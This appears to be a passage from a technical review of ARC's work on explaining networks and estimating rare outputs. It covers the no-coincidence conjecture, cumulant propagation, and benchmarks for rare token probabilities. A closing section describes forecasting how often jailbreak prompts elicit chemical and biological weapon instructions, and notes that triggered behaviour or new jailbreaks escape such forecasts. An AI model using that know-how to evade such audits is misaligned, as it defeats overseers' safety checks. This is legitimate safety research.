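*A computational no-coincidence principle* calls ARC's belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for its research agenda. An estimator of rare catastrophes needs an explanation of why a network behaves as it does. If a circuit could avoid a million expected failures without a reason that a program could check, a network might avoid catastrophic outputs in the same way, and no explanation would reveal that it was safe. Neyman writes that a refutation might lead ARC to stop believing that networks are explainable and change direction, unless the conjecture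 failed because of a flaw in how ARC stated it.

A proof of the conjecture would help less than a refutation would hurt, because the conjecture could be true thanks to a verifier that has nothing to do with structural explanations, and even a good verifier would leave open how to find the explanations in practice. Neyman doubts that a proof is possible, since he expects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't rule out a circuit that has property P by pure luck, however unlikely. He acknowledges that a refutation would have to show that every verifier fails on some circuit, without identifying the circuit. If someone exhibited a family of circuits and proved that they all had property P, that proof could itself serve as π.

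Nobody appears to have settled the conjecture, and ARC reports that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. There is little direct evidence for it. ARC looked at small circuits chosen at random from those with property P and found that each had an obvious structure that explained the property. But a small circuit has little room for anything hard to spot, and Neyman accepts that larger ones could be different.

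### Facts that are true for no reason

In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one critic argued that the informal principle is almost certainly false. Some mathematical patterns hold for an enormous range of numbers before breaking, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. The critic argued that it would itself be a coincidence if no surprising fact fell into both groups. ARC replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument, which may be short even when every proof is long or no proof exists. The formal conjecture doesn't mention proofs or restrict how V uses π.

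The critic answered that weakening "proof" to "heuristic argument" doesn't help, because most true statements are arbitrary. If a complicated program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, there may be no explanation beyond running it and seeing that it does. Hilton replied that a coincidence needs an explanation only when it is too unlikely to expect by chance, given the number of cases. Ten bits can distinguish about a thousand cases, so if something happens in 1% of them, we should expect about ten examples, and none of them needs an explanation.

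Property P passes this test easily. For n = 20, the random circuits that ARC suggests have 400 layers of 20 gates, and there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Each has the property with probability 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, so we shouldn't expect even one to have it by luck. This is a good answer to the point about arbitrary facts, but it shows only that something other than luck must be responsible. It doesn't show that a short string can describe the cause, or that a fast program could check the description. The critic still expected any system of heuristic arguments to have blind spots, as systems of proof do, and ARC is relying on intuition here.

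Another commenter asked whether memorizing a compressed version of the training data would count as an explanation of a network's low loss. ARC replied that it roughly would. If a network has learned that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", the explanation would have to include that fact, so an explanation of a large language model could be very large.

### Neural networks in place of circuits

Reversible circuits are very different from the networks that ARC wants to understand. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks that could replace them. The conjecture needs circuits whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because the calculation showing that property P is so unlikely assumes this. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson prove that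 deep random networks behave this way exactly when each neuron applies a nonlinear function whose average over normally distributed inputs is zero. They assume that the networks have no biases and that the weights are scaled to keep the signal the same size from layer to layer. Tanh meets the condition, and so does ReLU once its average of about 0.4 is subtracted.

Their proof tracks how the correlation between a network's responses to two inputs changes from layer to layer. If the correlation starts at 0.5, their formula gives 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 after the next three ReLU layers. It keeps rising toward 1, so a deep ReLU network responds to all inputs of the same size in nearly the same way. With the shifted ReLU, the correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and continues toward 0.

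The result is weaker than the corresponding one for reversible circuits, whose outputs have exponentially small dependence on one another. Dunbar and Aaronson prove only polynomially small dependence, and they note that a stronger bound may require exponentially wide networks. Their theorem also covers only random weights, not trained ones.

They also state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and n neurons per layer. Here, property P says that no input of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. They take no position on whether this conjecture is true. As stated in October 2025, it seems to have a flaw. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each makes all the outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of violations is one. If the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have no violations. Property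 P would then be too common for any verifier to accept every network that has it while rejecting 99% of random networks. One repair would be to require only that the first n/2 outputs are never all negative. The expected number of violations would then be 2^(n/2), and having none would again be an outrageous coincidence.

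## How can a network's average output be estimated without running it?

ARC's algorithm estimates a network's average output layer by layer. It starts with a short statistical summary of the inputs, uses it to calculate the corresponding summary of the first layer's activations, and repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output. Christiano and colleagues introduced this method, called cumulant propagation, for circuits that add and multiply numbers, and Wu and colleagues developed it for neural networks.

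The network is an MLP with known weights, and its inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the network ends in a threshold function, which returns 1 above some value and 0 below it, its average output is the probability that it returns 1.

### A network small enough to check

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The first layer computes the sums

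z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

and applies ReLU to each. The second layer has a single neuron, which computes y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) and outputs ReLU(y). Both z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians, but they share x₁, which gives them a correlation of 0.6.

This network is so small that we can find its average output exactly by integration, which gives 0.178. Nobody could do the same for a network with hundreds of neurons in each layer, but here the exact value lets us check the approximations.

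The crudest approximation is to run the average input, x₁ = x₂ = 0, through the network. This gives 0, which is too low. For example, −1 and 1 average 0, but after ReLU they average 0.5. To estimate the average after a ReLU, we therefore need to know how much its input varies.

### Means and variances

If a neuron's sum is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average after ReLU is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σ·exp(−μ²/2σ²)/√(2π),

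where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is less than t. When μ is 0, this comes to about 0.399σ. Both first-layer activations therefore have a mean of 0.399. Their average square is 0.5, because ReLU removes half of the distribution, so their variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

The mean of y is 0.399 − 0.399 = 0. If we assume that the two activations are independent, the variance of y is 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, and its standard deviation is 0.826. Treating y as Gaussian then gives an average output of 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329, which is 85% too high.

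Wu and colleagues call their version of this method mean propagation. It tracks a mean for every neuron but only one variance for the whole layer, the average of its neurons' variances. In the example, both activations have the same variance, so the result is again 0.329.

### Covariances

The activations in the example aren't independent. They tend to be large together, and when they are both large they partly cancel in y, so the correct variance of y is 0.682 minus twice their covariance.

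Covariance propagation tracks the covariance of every pair of neurons. The effect of multiplying by the weights is easy to calculate. If a layer's activations have means μ and a covariance table Σ, and W is the next table of weights, then the next layer's sums have means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. These formulas are exact for any distribution of activations. In the example, they give z₁ and z₂ a covariance of 0.6.

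The activation function is harder, and the usual tool is to approximate it by a polynomial. A Taylor series would work badly, because it describes a function near one point and ReLU has a corner at zero. A Hermite expansion fits the function over the whole range of values that a Gaussian is likely to take. For an activation function f and a Gaussian Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let u = (z − μ)/σ. Then

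f(z) = a₀ + a₁σ·He₁(u) + a₂σ²·He₂(u)/2! + a₃σ³·He₃(u)/3! + …

The Hermite polynomials are He₀(u) = 1, He₁(u) = u, He₂(u) = u² − 1, He₃(u) = u³ − 3u and so on. When u is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones averages zero, which lets us calculate each coefficient separately:

aₖ = E[f(Y)·Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ)]/σᵏ.

The coefficient a₀ is the average of f(Y), and a₁ is the average slope of f. Stopping after any term gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error under the Gaussian. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian, the coefficients start 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0, −0.399. Stopping at degree two gives

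ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

At z = 2 this polynomial is almost exactly right. At z = 1 it gives 0.90 instead of 1, and at the corner, z = 0, it gives 0.20 instead of 0.

Now suppose that two neurons have jointly Gaussian sums Z₁ and Z₂, with Hermite coefficients aₖ and bₖ. All the products of different Hermite polynomials average out, leaving

Cov[f(Z₁), f(Z₂)] = a₁b₁·Cov[Z₁, Z₂] + a₂b₂·Cov[Z₁, Z₂]²/2! + a₃b₃·Cov[Z₁, Z₂]³/3! + …

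In the example, the first term is 0.5² × 0.6 = 0.150 and the second is 0.399² × 0.6²/2 = 0.029. The third is zero, and the rest add about 0.001, for a total of 0.180. The variance of y falls to 0.322, and the estimated average output falls to 0.227, which is 27% too high.

Tracking every pair of neurons takes much more computation. whestbench's *Algorithm Ideas*, a guide for entrants to the ARC Whitebox Estimation Challenge, gives rough operation counts for a network of width 256 and depth 8. Running one input through the network takes about 1 million arithmetic operations. Mean propagation takes 2.7 million, and covariance propagation takes 404 million, as much as sampling nearly 400 inputs.

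### What a Gaussian leaves out

The remaining error in the example comes from treating y as Gaussian. For 35% of inputs, z₁ and z₂ are both negative, so both activations are 0 and y is exactly 0. A Gaussian has no such spike at 0, so y must take large values more often than a Gaussian to have the same variance.

Cumulants describe these departures. The first cumulant of a variable X, written κ[X], is its mean, and the second cumulant of a pair, κ[X, Y], is their covariance. Higher ones come from splitting up the average of a product. For three variables,

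E[XYZ] = κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z] + κ[X]κ[Y, Z] + κ[Y]κ[X, Z] + κ[Z]κ[X, Y] + κ[X, Y, Z].

The third cumulant κ[X, Y, Z] is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and covariances don't account for. Higher orders follow the same pattern, with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups. For a Gaussian, every cumulant above the second is zero. The presumption of independence sets κ[X, Y] to zero when we know nothing about it, and setting higher cumulants to zero for the same reason extends that presumption.

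Since y is symmetric around zero, its third cumulant is zero. Its fourth cumulant is E[y⁴] − 3·Var(y)² = 0.533 − 0.312 = 0.221. To get the correction, we multiply this by the fourth Hermite coefficient of ReLU, computed for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as y, and divide by 4!. The coefficient is −2.18, so the correction is −0.020 and the estimate becomes 0.206.

The same calculation works with a threshold function in place of the final ReLU. The last column of this table gives estimates of the probability that y is greater than 2.

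| What the estimate takes into account | Average output | Probability that y > 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.329 | 0.0077 |
| Covariance as well | 0.227 | 0.0002 |
| Fourth cumulant as well | 0.206 | 0.0026 |
| Everything (exact) | 0.178 | 0.0022 |

Including the covariance improves the estimate of the average but makes the estimated probability ten times too low, because a Gaussian with the right variance has too few large values. Adding the fourth cumulant corrects most of this error, but it is not enough for rarer events. The true probability that y is greater than 4 is about 7 in 100 million, and the estimate with the fourth cumulant is more than 300 times too low. Rare events depend on fine details of the distribution that have little effect on its average.

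The example is also unusually difficult, because y combines only two activations. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many weakly related numbers is close to Gaussian. If y summed 128 independent pairs like this one, scaled to keep its variance the same, its fourth cumulant would be 128 times smaller. Covariance propagation would then overestimate the average output by less than 0.0002. Wu and colleagues concentrate on wide networks for this reason.

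### Passing cumulants through a layer

The general algorithm tracks all cumulants up to a chosen order K. Mean propagation is the case K = 1, and covariance propagation is the case K = 2.

Cumulants pass through a matrix multiplication exactly, because they are multilinear, meaning that we can expand a sum in any position as we would expand a product. For example, κ[2X + 3Y, Z] = 2κ[X, Z] + 3κ[Y, Z]. If R₁ and R₂ are the two activations in the example, the fourth cumulant of y = R₁ − R₂ is

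κ[R₁, R₁, R₁, R₁] − 4κ[R₁, R₁, R₁, R₂] + 6κ[R₁, R₁, R₂, R₂] − 4κ[R₁, R₂, R₂, R₂] + κ[R₂, R₂, R₂, R₂].

For a layer of n neurons, the cumulants of order k form a table with nᵏ entries. As in the expansion of (R₁ − R₂)⁴, the algorithm multiplies this table by the weights once for each of its k dimensions. A bias, a constant that many networks add to each neuron's sum, changes only the mean.

At the activation function, the algorithm uses a generalization of the covariance formula. Each term multiplies one Hermite coefficient per output neuron by cumulants of the sums that entered the layer. The formula includes only terms whose cumulants link all the output neurons. For example, a third-order cumulant of the activations of neurons 1, 2 and 3 can come from a third-order cumulant of their sums, or from a covariance between 1 and 2 together with a covariance between 2 and 3. Gaussian inputs have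 no third-order cumulants, but a network with such inputs can acquire them at its first activation function through the second route.

For a function such as ReLU, the full formula has infinitely many terms, so the algorithm must leave most of them out. Wu and colleagues found that leaving them out naively causes errors that don't shrink as the network gets wider. They made two changes to fix this and a third to reduce the amount of computation.

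### Power cumulants

In a wide random network, two different neurons in a layer of width n have a typical correlation of about 1/√n. At width 256 that is 1/16, which makes the second term of the covariance formula about 2% as large as the first. Keeping only the first term is therefore a good approximation, and it gets better as the network gets wider.

This approximation fails for a neuron paired with itself, since that correlation is 1 at any width. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25, while the true variance is 0.341. Adding more terms reduces the error, but any fixed number of them leaves an error that doesn't depend on width.

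The solution is to expand f² as well as f. Its average gives the variance exactly, as E[f²] − E[f]², with no series to cut short. Higher-order cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once work similarly. For two activations X and Y,

κ[X, X, Y] = κ[X², Y] − 2κ[X]κ[X, Y],

so the algorithm can treat X² as a separate variable and calculate its covariance with Y, using the Hermite coefficients of f². Wu and colleagues call quantities such as κ[X², Y] power cumulants.

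Their covariance propagation therefore calculates variances exactly for Gaussian sums but keeps only the first term of the covariance between different neurons. In the two-neuron example, where the correlation is 0.6, this gives a covariance of 0.150 instead of the exact 0.180, and an average output of 0.246. Kuang and Lin published a method in 2026 that calculates these covariances exactly too. Wu and colleagues' error analysis implies that using the exact covariances would make very little difference in wide random networks.

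### One extra number when K is odd

The algorithm can leave out cumulants above order K only if they are small enough. Wu and colleagues aim for a mean squared error that shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows, and most of the omitted cumulants are small enough for that. When K is odd, the exceptions are cumulants of order K + 1 in which every neuron appears an even number of times. For K = 1, these are the variances, which don't shrink with width. For K = 3, they include κ[X, X, Y, Y], whose square shrinks like 1/n², more slowly than the target of 1/n³.

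Tracking all of these separately would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm tracks only their total, called the full trace. For K = 1, the full trace amounts to the single average variance in mean propagation. One number is enough because every neuron in the next layer combines all the neurons in this one with random weights, so the differences between individual neurons mostly average out. This reasoning relies on the weights being random. An "augmented" version of the algorithm keeps more information about order K + 1 but needs more computation.

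### Storing the cumulants in factored form

For K = 3 and width n = 256, the largest table has n³ entries, about 17 million. Multiplying it by the weights takes a number of operations proportional to n⁴.

The factorized version of the algorithm stores three smaller tables, each with n rows, instead of this table. You would recover the cumulant for neurons i, j and k by taking row i of one table, row j of another and row k of the third, multiplying them column by column and adding up the products, then averaging the results over the different ways of assigning the neurons to the tables. To pass the cumulants through a matrix multiplication, the algorithm only has to multiply each small table by the weights, which takes about n³ operations. This representation is possible because the new third-order cumulants created by the activation function consist largely of products of covariances, which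 already have this form.

The final estimate is the same as before, but every layer adds 6n columns to the small tables, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth instead of in proportion to it. For a ReLU network of width 256 with four hidden layers, the largest terms in the operation counts that Wu and colleagues report add up to about 57 billion for the full table and 11 billion for the factored one. A similar factorization works for any K of 3 or more. In their theorems, the method beats sampling with the factorization and only matches it without.

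### Fitting a simple model to each layer

Covariance propagation is one of a family of methods that Gabriel Wu (2025) names and defines in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. (Gabriel Wu, Hilton's co-author on rare outputs of language models, is not the Wilson Wu who is first author of the 2026 paper.) At each layer, a deduction-projection estimator calculates exactly how the layer changes the current distribution. The result is usually too complicated to work with, so the estimator replaces it with the closest distribution from some simple family. Without these replacements, the final answer would be exact.

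To design such an estimator, you choose a simple family of distributions and a measure of closeness. Covariance propagation uses Gaussians and a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which the closest Gaussian has the same means and covariances as the original distribution. Wu compares this to assumed density filtering, a statistical method that updates a probability distribution with each new measurement and then replaces it with a Gaussian.

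Wu also suggests richer families of distributions, such as mixtures of several Gaussians. In the two-neuron example, suppose we describe y by a spike at exactly 0 with probability 35% and a Gaussian for the other 65%, with its variance chosen to keep the overall variance correct. The estimated average output is then 0.182, while a single Gaussian gives 0.227 and the exact value is 0.178. But a layer of 256 ReLU neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of active and inactive neurons, so an estimator could give only a few of them their own components, and it would need a way to identify the ones that matter.

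In the theory of heuristic estimators, an argument π would do that. A deduction-projection estimator doesn't take arguments as a separate input. Wu suggests we can say either that the designer has built the arguments into the method or that the choice of simple family is itself the argument. He thinks the distinction matters little once there is a concrete algorithm.

Cumulant propagation with K above 2 doesn't fit the definition neatly, because no set of simple distributions corresponds to it. A distribution with a nonzero third cumulant must have infinitely many other nonzero cumulants, so a list that stops at the third describes no real distribution. Estimates based on such a list can break provable limits, for example by giving a negative probability.

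Some of these calculations need numerical integration, which evaluates a function at many points, much as sampling does. When the means aren't zero, the exact covariance of two ReLU activations depends on an integral with no simple formula. Wu considers avoiding the integral by applying ReLU to one neuron at a time and fitting a new Gaussian after each step. For a pair of neurons, this gives the same covariance as stopping after the first Hermite term. He prefers the integral because, he argues, a program can cover the whole range of possibilities in one or two dimensions, so it doesn't have to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones it has checked. Wu and colleagues also use 100 chosen points to calculate the Hermite coefficients of two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. They concede that this is arguably not sample-free and leave the question open.

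### Earlier work

Many of the techniques come from research on how uncertainty about a network's input affects its output. In 1999, Frey and Hinton gave formulas for the mean and variance of several activation functions, including ReLU, under a Gaussian input. In 2018, Gast and Roth derived formulas for passing means and variances through a network, but not the covariances between neurons. Also in 2018, Bibi and colleagues derived a covariance formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The series for covariances given above is from a 2024 paper by Wright and colleagues.

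A 2022 paper by Fischer and colleagues comes very close to the later algorithm. It explains how to pass cumulants through an MLP using Hermite expansions, and describes training small networks this way, including on images of handwritten digits, but its implementation and error analysis focus on means and covariances. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order and worked out how its error depends on width.

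Cumulant propagation takes the weights of one specific network and averages over its inputs. Most theoretical work on wide random networks instead fixes the input and studies how the output varies when the weights are random, as Dunbar and Aaronson did. Those results describe a typical network, so they can't be used to tell whether one particular network is more dangerous than another with the same architecture.

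## How well were rare outputs of language models estimated?

Cumulant propagation works on MLPs with Gaussian inputs. Language models have a more complicated design and take text as input, so Wu and Hilton used simpler methods when they tested low probability estimation on them in 2024. They compared four algorithms on outputs that occur less than once in 100,000 inputs. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC's post accompanying their paper, calls this a simple setting for comparing methods.

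### The benchmark

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Chatbots usually pick the next token partly at random, but Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so each input had exactly one output. The task was to estimate the probability that a particular target token has the highest logit when the input is random. The target tokens were harmless, since the benchmark tests only the accuracy of the estimates.

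The models were three small transformers (the design behind today's chatbots) with one, two and four layers. Each had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and used 512 activations to represent each position in the text. The inputs came from eight distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, text in capitals, and English and Spanish words. Each token was drawn independently of the others, so the inputs looked little like real prompts.

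Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted how often each token ranked highest. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each algorithm could run the model only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times. In that many runs, ordinary sampling has less than a 1% chance of seeing a token whose probability is 10⁻⁷ even once.

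The "true" probabilities are themselves sample averages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a follow-up by Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, calculates that a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 2³² runs, which gives a typical error of 48%. At 10⁻⁷, the typical error is 5%.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, the loss is

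p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss is zero when the estimate is exact. It depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate e, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Squaring the error in the logarithm would treat the two equally, but it would favor the wrong estimate when the probability is uncertain. Suppose a token's probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The squared logarithmic error is then minimized in expectation by an estimate of 10⁻⁷, whereas the Itakura–Saito loss favors the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

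Because an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate x to axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c for each method and distribution to minimize the loss, leaving out the token they were scoring. This adjustment affects the results, and it uses the true probabilities of the other tokens, which nobody would have in practice.

### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

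Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common than it is under the original distribution D. To correct for the change, it weights each input by its probability under D divided by its probability under q. Suppose the model ranks the target token first for one in a million inputs from D, and q makes all of those inputs a thousand times more likely. In 65,536 runs, we would expect about 66 hits with q, while ordinary sampling would probably find none. Each hit has a weight of one thousandth, so the estimate is about one in a million.

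The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every triggering input. But a good q is hard to find, and if q makes some of those inputs extremely unlikely, most runs will miss them and the estimate will usually be too low.

The first of Wu and Hilton's methods is independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS). It computes the gradient of the target's logit, which shows how a small change at each position in the input would raise or lower that logit. Averaging this over many inputs gives every possible token v at position i a score sᵢ(v), an estimate of how much it contributes to the target's logit. The new distribution is

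qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v)·exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where pᵢ(v) is the token's original probability and T is a constant that controls how strongly q favors high scores. With T = 1, a token that scores two points higher than another becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to it. The algorithm draws inputs from q, uses them to improve the scores, and repeats.

ITGIS chooses each token separately, so it can miss a target that occurs only when two particular tokens appear together. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) instead samples whole inputs from a distribution q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x. The algorithm can't draw from q directly, so it takes a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, runs the model on the changed input, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs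 in proportion to q. The formula gives q only up to a constant factor, which the algorithm also has to estimate.

### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs from D, fits a probability distribution to the internal numbers it records, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. It doesn't search for inputs that trigger the target.

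Gaussian logit difference (GLD) records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, estimates the gap's mean and standard deviation, and treats it as Gaussian. For example, if the target trails by 12 points on average with a standard deviation of 2.4, the gap has to be five standard deviations smaller than average for the target to have the highest logit. Under a Gaussian, this happens about three times in ten million. As with the two-neuron network, the estimate could be far off if the true distribution isn't Gaussian that far from its mean.

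Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works with the 512 activations from which the model calculates its logits:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record these activations.
2. Rescale them so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. This is called whitening.
3. Find the shortest vector of whitened activations that would make the model output the target. Split each recorded activation vector into a part along this direction and a remainder.
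4. Presume that the two parts are independent, and combine every part from step 3 with every remainder. This gives 65,536² combinations, about 4.3 billion.
5. Count the fraction of combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

The program can count the combinations that produce the target without testing all 4.3 billion. For any given remainder, a combination produces the target exactly when its first part falls within some interval, so the program sorts the first parts and then quickly counts those in the interval.

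QLD uses the same idea as ARC's example of three independent conditions. If the target requires both an unusual value along the chosen direction and an unusual remainder, and each occurs in one input in 10,000, then each would appear six or seven times in QLD's samples. QLD could then estimate the joint probability as 10⁻⁸ even if no sample had both.

Unlike cumulant propagation, both methods use sampling. They fit a pattern to the activations produced by ordinary random inputs and rely on that pattern continuing where there is no data.

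### The original result

Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat naive sampling. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS tended to do better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being harder to approximate by adding up separate contributions from each token. QLD's accuracy leveled off below that of importance sampling, so more compute would not have closed the gap.

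Naive sampling was an easy baseline to beat. With 65,536 runs, it gave an estimate of zero for most of the targets, and the adjustment turned every zero into the same constant b. Naive sampling therefore did little better than guessing one probability for every token.

In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a commenter who calls ARC's agenda "our agenda" describes this as a negative result, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, and adds that first experiments are not conclusive. That was a fair reading at the time, but the follow-up makes the result less clear.

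### The ranking without the adjustment

Parulekar and Liu tested QLD, ITGIS and MHIS again in 2026 on the same models and distributions. They fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which had wrongly rejected some valid solutions when looking for the shortest vector in step 3. They also dropped the adjustment that relied on true probabilities and scored the raw estimates, using a new loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. One version of this loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally. These are its averages over the eight distributions, where lower is better:

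| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

QLD now beats both importance-sampling methods at every size, mainly because those methods often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. For a token with probability 10⁻⁷, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 330, while an estimate ten times too high gives a loss of only 3. The large average losses for MHIS and ITGIS therefore largely reflect how often they returned zero.

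This comparison is closer to real use than the original one, since an auditor wouldn't have true probabilities for adjusting the estimates. But the huge penalty for estimates of zero is somewhat artificial, because a sensible auditor whose search found nothing wouldn't report a probability of exactly zero. The size of the penalty depends on a constant that Parulekar and Liu had to choose, and larger values make importance sampling look much better. ITGIS also did better than QLD on one distribution, a list of phrases such as "A for American", in the one-layer and two-layer models.

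None of the methods was accurate. QLD's average loss on the one-layer model was 67, the same as if every estimate were about 1,300 times too high, although a few very bad estimates could also produce that average. QLD overestimates most for the rarest tokens, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the presumption of independence in step 4. Whitening removes correlations, but two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, for example by both tending to be extreme on the same inputs.

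The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS). It fits a distribution to whitened activations and then approaches the rare output in stages. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It discards the lowest-scoring 60%, replaces them with copies of the survivors, and randomly perturbs all the vectors while keeping their scores above that round's cutoff and the vectors plausible under the fitted distribution. It repeats this until the survivors produce the target. The estimate is the product of the survival rates, so 18 rounds with 40% surviving each time give a probability of about 7 in 100 million.

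GA-AMLS had the lowest average loss at every model size. On the two-layer model, however, it effectively tied with QLD, and its lead disappeared when Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable true probabilities. When they penalized underestimates more heavily, QLD did better than GA-AMLS at every size, because QLD mostly overestimates. GA-AMLS also took about 400 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 for QLD, 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS.

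The choice of fitted distribution greatly affected GA-AMLS's estimates. The method normally uses a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian. In a small test with hexadecimal inputs and 12 target tokens, 8% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low with the Student-t, compared with 92% with a Gaussian.

### Do the reasons for internal methods hold up?

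Although importance sampling performed best in their comparison, Wu and Hilton argue for continued work on methods that use a model's internals. Their clearest argument uses a model that outputs SHA-256 hashes. Reasoning about that model's structure gives an estimate that no search could provide.

This example doesn't show that QLD would succeed there. QLD splits each activation vector into two parts, so with 65,536 samples the smallest nonzero probability it can return is 1/65,536², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. To reach the hash model's 2⁻²⁵⁶, it would have to split each vector into at least 16 independent parts. Wu and Hilton present QLD as an early proof of concept for estimates based on the presumption of independence.

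The follow-up provides some evidence that searches also fail on ordinary language models without cryptography. ITGIS got steadily worse as the models got deeper, while QLD got slightly better. But three models with at most four layers are too few to establish a trend, and MHIS did not get worse.

Wu and Hilton also argue that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is much like adversarial training on the triggering inputs that the search has found, because the estimate is above zero only if the search has found some. Training against an estimate that doesn't depend on finding such inputs wouldn't be limited to the ones found. Activation extrapolation is only a partial step toward such an estimate, because if a trigger leaves no trace in ordinary activations, the distribution fitted to them would contain no trace of it either. Also, when estimates are wrong by factors of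 hundreds, training could lower the estimate without making the output any rarer.

Internal methods also have a practical advantage that the benchmark doesn't show. Importance sampling requires the probability of each input under D. That is easy to calculate when every token is an independent random draw, but nobody knows the exact probability of a real user's prompt. QLD needs only a collection of inputs from D. It can also reuse the same activations for every target, while importance sampling needs a new search for each one. The searches for 256 targets take about 17 million runs in total, and ordinary sampling with that many runs would give usable estimates for every token with a probability above about one in a million.

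### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, extrapolate from a model's outputs instead of its activations. A model that picks tokens partly at random may refuse a harmful request nearly every time but still have a small chance of complying, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. Even if the model never complies in a small test, these probabilities can show how close each prompt came to succeeding. Jones and colleagues use the highest probabilities from the test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set of prompts.

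The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They base the line on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On this line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 at 10,000 and 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then elicit the behavior about 2% of the time.

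The researchers tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, from before Anthropic trained them to act as assistants. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making the substance. The method used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

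Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, or of a key word in it, rather than how often the model gave useful instructions, because that probability can be calculated from a single run of the model. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten riskiest prompts in the test set, and they assume that later prompts come from the same distribution. A new kind of jailbreak would violate that assumption. So would a model that becomes harmful only in response to a trigger missing from the test set, because none of the test prompts would have a raised score to extrapolate from.

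The method therefore addresses a different problem from Wu and Hilton's. It forecasts what will happen when the same kind of prompt arrives a hundred times as often. It works on commercial chatbots and requires no theory of the model's internals, but it can only extrapolate a trend that has already appeared in the test.

### Larger models

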